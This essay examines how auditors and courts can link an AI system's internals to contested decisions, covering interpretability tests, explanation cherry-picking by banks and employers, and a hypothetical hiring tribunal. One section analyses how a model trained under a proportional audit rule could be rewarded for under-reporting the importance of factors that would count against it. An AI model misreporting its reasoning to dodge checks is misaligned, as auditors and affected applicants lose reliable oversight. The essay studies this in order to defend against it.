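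Networks with random weights do well on these tests because the input already contains much of the information. A random lending network would still carry the number of missed payments in some form, and a probe could read it. To claim that the network learned to track missed payments during training, the auditor needs to show how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random one.

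A researcher can also randomise only one block of layers to see whether that block matters, or use a partly trained copy of the network to see when a feature appeared. For a fitted decision model, she can shuffle the decisions among the applicants, which should bring the weights close to zero. Passing any of these controls shows only that the method responds to something real in the network or the decisions, and that may still have several explanations.

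### Repeating the tests on the deployed system

The auditor needs to test the version of the software that made the decision about the applicant, with the same instructions and cutoff. Barez and colleagues list failure under deployment among the risks of relying on mechanistic research, so the auditor should also repeat the main tests on a sample of real applications that includes the applicant's.

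A link between a model's parameters and a loan refusal fails if, for example, a formula meant to reproduce the model's decisions matches 95% of them on invented applications but only 80% on real ones, or if removing the part of the model thought to track missed payments doesn't affect the applicant's result. It also fails if the bank has replaced the model and kept no copy, because the auditor can then describe the new model but can't explain why the old one refused the applicant.

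### Whether prediction and control are enough

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method for finding algorithms in networks. Critics argued that the method could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Its defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also treats explanations as useful models, but notes that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

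This pragmatic standard is reasonable when a bank wants to fix its software or tell an applicant what would change her result, but it is less adequate for assigning blame. Suppose a bank's network wrongly refuses self-employed applicants, and one of the network's components came from a supplier. One explanation puts the fault in the supplier's component, and another puts it in the part the bank trained. Both predict the refusals, and an edit in either place stops them. An engineer could use either explanation, but the supplier and the bank would each have good reason to prefer the one that puts the fault in the other's part.

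When several explanations remain after testing, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. The bank can't make its preferred explanation the only one left by asking fewer questions of the network, because dropping questions can't rule out any more explanations. A forum can still assign blame on any point where the remaining explanations agree. In this case, whichever component was at fault, the bank released the network without checking how it treated the self-employed.

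### Which tests each claim must pass

| Test | Summary claim | Mechanism claim | Human-likeness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover known parameters | Required if the auditor reports individual weights | Required; for a decomposition, the method should find the known parts of a test network | Required for the models of both the system and the people |
| Predict held-out decisions | Required | Required | Required for both |
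| Refit with other samples, seeds and formulas | Required if the auditor reports individual weights | Required | Required for both |
| Look for a rival explanation | Not required for prediction; required before ranking reasons | Required | Required for both, including rivals that don't decide as people do |
| Intervene on the supposed cause | Change the application, if the summary will be used to advise applicants | Change the inside of the system | Change the inside of the system, and find comparable evidence about people's steps |
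| Run on a random system | Shuffle the decisions | Randomise the network | Randomise the network, and check that a clearly non-human system fails the comparison |
| Repeat on the deployed version and real cases | Required | Required | Required, with people deciding the same cases |

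## Using a link to hold someone to account

A link that passes these tests gives a court or regulator evidence about how a system decides. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much that evidence is worth. Some hope that courts will one day review a system's reasoning directly, while others would rather examine the people and procedures around it.

### Inspecting the system or reviewing the process

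The case for inspection starts from how little anyone can find out about why a human official made a decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a claims examiner who turns down a disability application. She writes down her reasons, but nobody can check that they led her to refuse, and she may not know herself. Caputo argues that American law has long dealt with this by reviewing procedure instead of substance. Judges can't redo an expert's analysis, so they ask whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. Officials then learn to produce paperwork that passes review, whatever they were thinking when they decided.

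AI systems can't reliably describe their own reasoning either, but Caputo calls them "mechanistically inspectable" in a way that human brains are not. If the methods improve, a court might learn whether a model really considered an alternative that a member of the public had proposed. The law could then drop some of the paperwork it requires of human officials.

Caputo accepts that this is speculative, and he suggests something more modest that agencies could do now. They would keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, data, test results and changes, and have independent auditors check it. Courts would then presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw that the audit had missed. He prefers this to making agencies explain each AI-assisted decision, because an agency could satisfy that demand with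 a plausible story about the output.

A serious problem with trying to review a system's reasoning is that inspection may produce too many explanations. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to a tiny network and still found tens of thousands of explanations for it. A court can also have a model decide altered files, which it can't do with a human examiner, but this doesn't require reading the parameters.

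Cobbe and colleagues also start from administrative law, in their case English, but they put much less weight on the model. English public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, and courts generally ask whether a body decided properly, not whether it reached the right decision. For example, they ask whether it considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check much of this without understanding the model, by looking at which factors the designers chose, what data they trained it on, what information about the person went into it and how staff used the result.

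*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives the example of an American healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients, because its designers had made it predict past healthcare costs instead of health needs. An auditor who understood every parameter would have found a system that predicted costs, as its designers intended. The mistake was choosing to predict costs, and an auditor should look for it in the records of why the organisation wanted the system and how it defined the problem.

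Records show what people meant a model to do, which may differ from what it learned. Suppose an employer removes age from its application form and documents the change. The model might still infer age from graduation dates, and the records would not show this. Cobbe and colleagues recognise that such proxies are a problem, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it uses one. They also warn that incomplete records can misdirect blame, and that an organisation can hide what matters by disclosing too much.

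The two proposals overlap substantially. Caputo's dossier contains much of what Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record, and their process includes testing and audits. The proposals differ mainly on whether evidence from inside a system could eventually replace some of the procedure. Such evidence might replace procedures that exist only to check whether an official's stated reasons were genuine. But it can't show whether the organisation should have used the system for this purpose, or how many wrongful refusals it should have tolerated. Caputo himself wants agencies to put such choices on the record.

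### Tracing human intentions

Hilbert focuses more on who should answer for a harm than on how the system produced it. He argues that every machine learning system begins with a goal that a person chose, and that people make further choices when they train it, deploy it, give it instructions and monitor the results. For each choice, a court would ask who made it, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility that party should bear.

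He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer doesn't choose how any one roll lands, but it chooses the shape of the die, so it is partly responsible for the outcomes this shape makes likely. Its responsibility for an outcome grows with how specifically it intended that outcome, or how clearly it should have foreseen it.

This is useful when several companies each blame another, but intention does less of the work than Hilbert suggests. If human intentions lie behind every output, finding one doesn't separate a careful developer from a careless one. What separates them is what each could have foreseen and prevented, which courts already consider in negligence cases. Hilbert might not mind this objection, since he insists that the law needs no new categories. (He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation about social media algorithms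 and AI.)

He also concedes that a claimant may be unable to trace a harm to a particular parameter or configuration decision. He therefore proposes a presumption against the company. When a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A claimant could then win without linking parameters to decisions, and the company would have good reason to look for such a link.

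*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) instead proposes measures of an autonomous system's own agency and intention, which investigators could use after an unintended harm. A high score might help them understand what the system was pursuing, but they would still need to work out which person or organisation is accountable for the harm.

### When the party under scrutiny picks the explanation

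The organisation that made a decision usually writes the explanation for it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that this is harmless when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. But a bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to give her one that she can't contest.

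Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank also has many explanations to choose from. It can choose the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the group of people the method compares the applicant with. It can even influence the explanations by training the model to have a slightly different boundary between approval and refusal.

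In one demonstration, four standard methods explained the same model's prediction about the same person, using 12 attributes. One method showed a strong contribution from the first attribute, while another gave the most weight to the ninth, though nobody had tampered with either method. The bank with the logistic regression could also choose between explanations, to a lesser extent, since it could change its second reason for refusing an applicant by comparing her with a different group.

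Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable for disputes. They argue that anyone unwilling to trust organisations with this much discretion would have to forbid opaque models and favour interpretable ones. They wrote before the Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation, so their account of the law is out of date, but their argument about incentives doesn't depend on that account.

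In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who discussed explanations under the GDPR were split on whether there is a conflict of interest, leaning slightly towards no. One suggested that a simple, well-framed explanation could resolve conflicts. That may well be true of most refusals, but it is less reassuring when an honest explanation would expose the bank to a discrimination claim.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how easily an auditor could catch an organisation that picks flattering counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. In one invented example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. It would have approved a man with the same job who earned €28,000. It would also have approved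 her at 31, with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

The explanation that mentions gender changes only two facts, while the other changes three but is slightly closer on a standard measure of distance. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at both, choose the second and then announce that it always reports the closest alternative.

Hinns and colleagues also tried this on census data, generating ten possible explanations for each person. An imaginary provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who had the code and all ten explanations would have found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, a random sample of 10 will contain none about 43% of the time, and the auditor needs 36 cases to bring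 that below 5%. The hidden selection was easier to detect when the provider claimed to report the closest alternative, because fewer explanations tied for first place.

An auditor who doesn't know the random seeds will find it harder to detect deliberate selection, because chance variation could easily hide it. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair avoiding the sensitive attributes. In 25 of the pairs, the run that avoided them needed fewer changes on average. Even an auditor with full access to the stated procedure can't see alternatives that the provider tried and never disclosed.

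### Limiting the choice

Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over trying to catch selection afterwards, because detection is difficult. A lender could register its explanation method, random seed, comparison group and tie-breaking rule before it receives any applications. This would stop it changing the method to suit a particular complaint. But it could still try twenty methods on last year's applicants and register the most flattering, so having a regulator choose the method would be safer.

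The auditor also needs access to the model itself. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that a company can pass off an unfair model as fair, even when everyone can see its predictions, if auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model. A company that claims trade secrets could disclose them to the court, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Caputo would also let the challenger's experts see them in confidence where appropriate, and would have public bodies write audit rights into their contracts with suppliers.

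She shouldn't let the explanation determine what she checks, either. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses an auditor who checks each factor in proportion to the importance the model reports for it. If $k$ is the number of checks she can afford and $p_j$ is the reported importance of factor $j$, the expected number of checks on that factor is

$$
\sigma_j = k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}
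$$

Suppose an auditor can make two checks and allocates them in proportion to the importances a hiring model reports, which are 0.6 for experience, 0.3 for qualifications and 0.1 for career gaps. Career gaps then get 0.2 checks on average. If the model reports 0 for career gaps, they get none, so training under this rule can reward a model for under-reporting factors where a check would count against it. The remedy is to guarantee every factor a minimum level of checking, whatever the model reports.

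The organisation also has to keep old versions of the model. Caputo wants agencies to log every change and give notice of any update that substantially alters the results, the factors behind them or the groups they affect. An agency could check for such changes by running the old and new versions on the same cases. Cobbe and colleagues would add records of how staff used the output, but only those a likely reviewer would need.

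### A rejected job applicant

In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 2,000 applications for an accounting job. A language model from an outside supplier scores each one from 0 to 100, and recruiters interview everyone who scores 70 or more. One applicant has a 14-month gap between jobs. She scores 64, and her rejection letter includes a sentence from the model about "limited recent experience". She complains to a tribunal that the gap counted against her. The employer has kept the model, its instructions, her application and the logs, so the tribunal appoints an auditor to examine them.

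The auditor first tests the claim that the gap lowered the applicant's score. She can do this without reading any parameters, by removing the gap and scoring the application again. But extending the previous job by 14 months to close the gap would also add experience, which could itself raise the score and favor the applicant's case. So before she sees any results, she writes four versions that vary the gap and the experience separately. The model's scores vary from run to run, so she scores each version 50 times and takes the average.

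| | With the gap | Without the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual experience | 64 | 71 |
| 14 months more experience | 68 | 75 |

The gap lowers her score by 7 points at either level of experience. Extending her previous job would have made the difference look like 11. If the scores for any one version have a standard deviation of 3, each average is accurate to within about a point, so the 7-point difference is not due to chance.

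We can be less sure that the gap kept her from getting an interview, because the employer scored her only once. If the scores follow a bell curve, her application would reach the cutoff of 70 in about 2% of runs with the gap and 63% without it. The gap took away most of her chance, but she might have missed the cutoff even without it.

The claim would fail if removing the gap alone made no difference, or if harmless changes to the dates changed the score just as much. If the employer had deleted the model, the claim would be unproven, and the tribunal might reasonably hold the deletion against the employer. The sentence in the rejection letter can't settle the claim, because a model's stated reasons can differ from what drove its decision.

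The applicant also alleges that her score fell because the system treats gaps as a sign of unreliability, but the 7-point drop fits other explanations equally well. The model might treat a gap as a sign that her skills are out of date, or it might favour applications that resemble those of past recruits. It might also associate gaps with caring for a child, which could be more serious for the employer. As *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out, whether a hiring decision is legal can depend on whether it rested, even indirectly, on a protected characteristic.

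The auditor can narrow down these explanations by adding information to the application and measuring the penalty again. Suppose a reference praising the applicant's attendance cuts the penalty from 7 points to 2, while an accounting course completed during the gap cuts it only to 6. That is evidence that the model treats the gap as a sign of unreliability rather than outdated skills. She could then look inside the network for a part that responds to descriptions of missed deadlines and unexplained absences, and check whether the gap activates it. If so, suppressing that part should shrink the penalty for gaps without changing penalties for other things, such as poor qualifications.

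The allegation would lose most of its support if the course removed the penalty and the reference didn't, or if suppressing the part changed nothing. It would also be doubtful if the part responded to any unusual date, or if a different part explained the penalty equally well. Parameters matter most for this allegation, but researchers have so far traced only much simpler steps, mostly in much smaller models, so the auditor probably can't establish it. She should report that a good attendance reference removed most of the penalty, and avoid telling the tribunal what the system "thinks" of people with gaps.

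Finally, the applicant says that the employer is answerable. No parameter can settle this, because it depends on the contract with the supplier, what each company knew, and what the law required of them. The auditor therefore asks who wrote the instructions and chose the cutoff, whether anyone tested the effect of gaps beforehand, and what the supplier said about it. She also checks whether recruiters ever read applications that scored below 70.

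Suppose the employer instructed the model to favour "a steady work history", and the logs show that nobody opened the applicant's file. Under Hilbert's scheme, the employer would bear much of the responsibility because it chose how to deploy the model. The supplier's share would depend partly on whether it failed to warn the employer despite knowing that its model penalised employment gaps.

The case against the employer would be much weaker if the logs showed that a recruiter had read the application and rejected it for another reason before the score arrived. If the supplier had changed the model without telling anyone, some of the responsibility would probably shift to the supplier, but the employer would still have to explain why it wasn't monitoring the results.

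The parameters also can't show whether a gap should count. A small penalty might be defensible if the job requires detailed knowledge of this year's tax rules, but hard to defend if the job is filing invoices. The tribunal has to decide this from evidence about the work, and it can do so without knowing whether the model associates gaps with unreliability. If it finds the penalty unjustified and has the power to do so, it could order the employer to interview her and rescore everyone else who had a gap.
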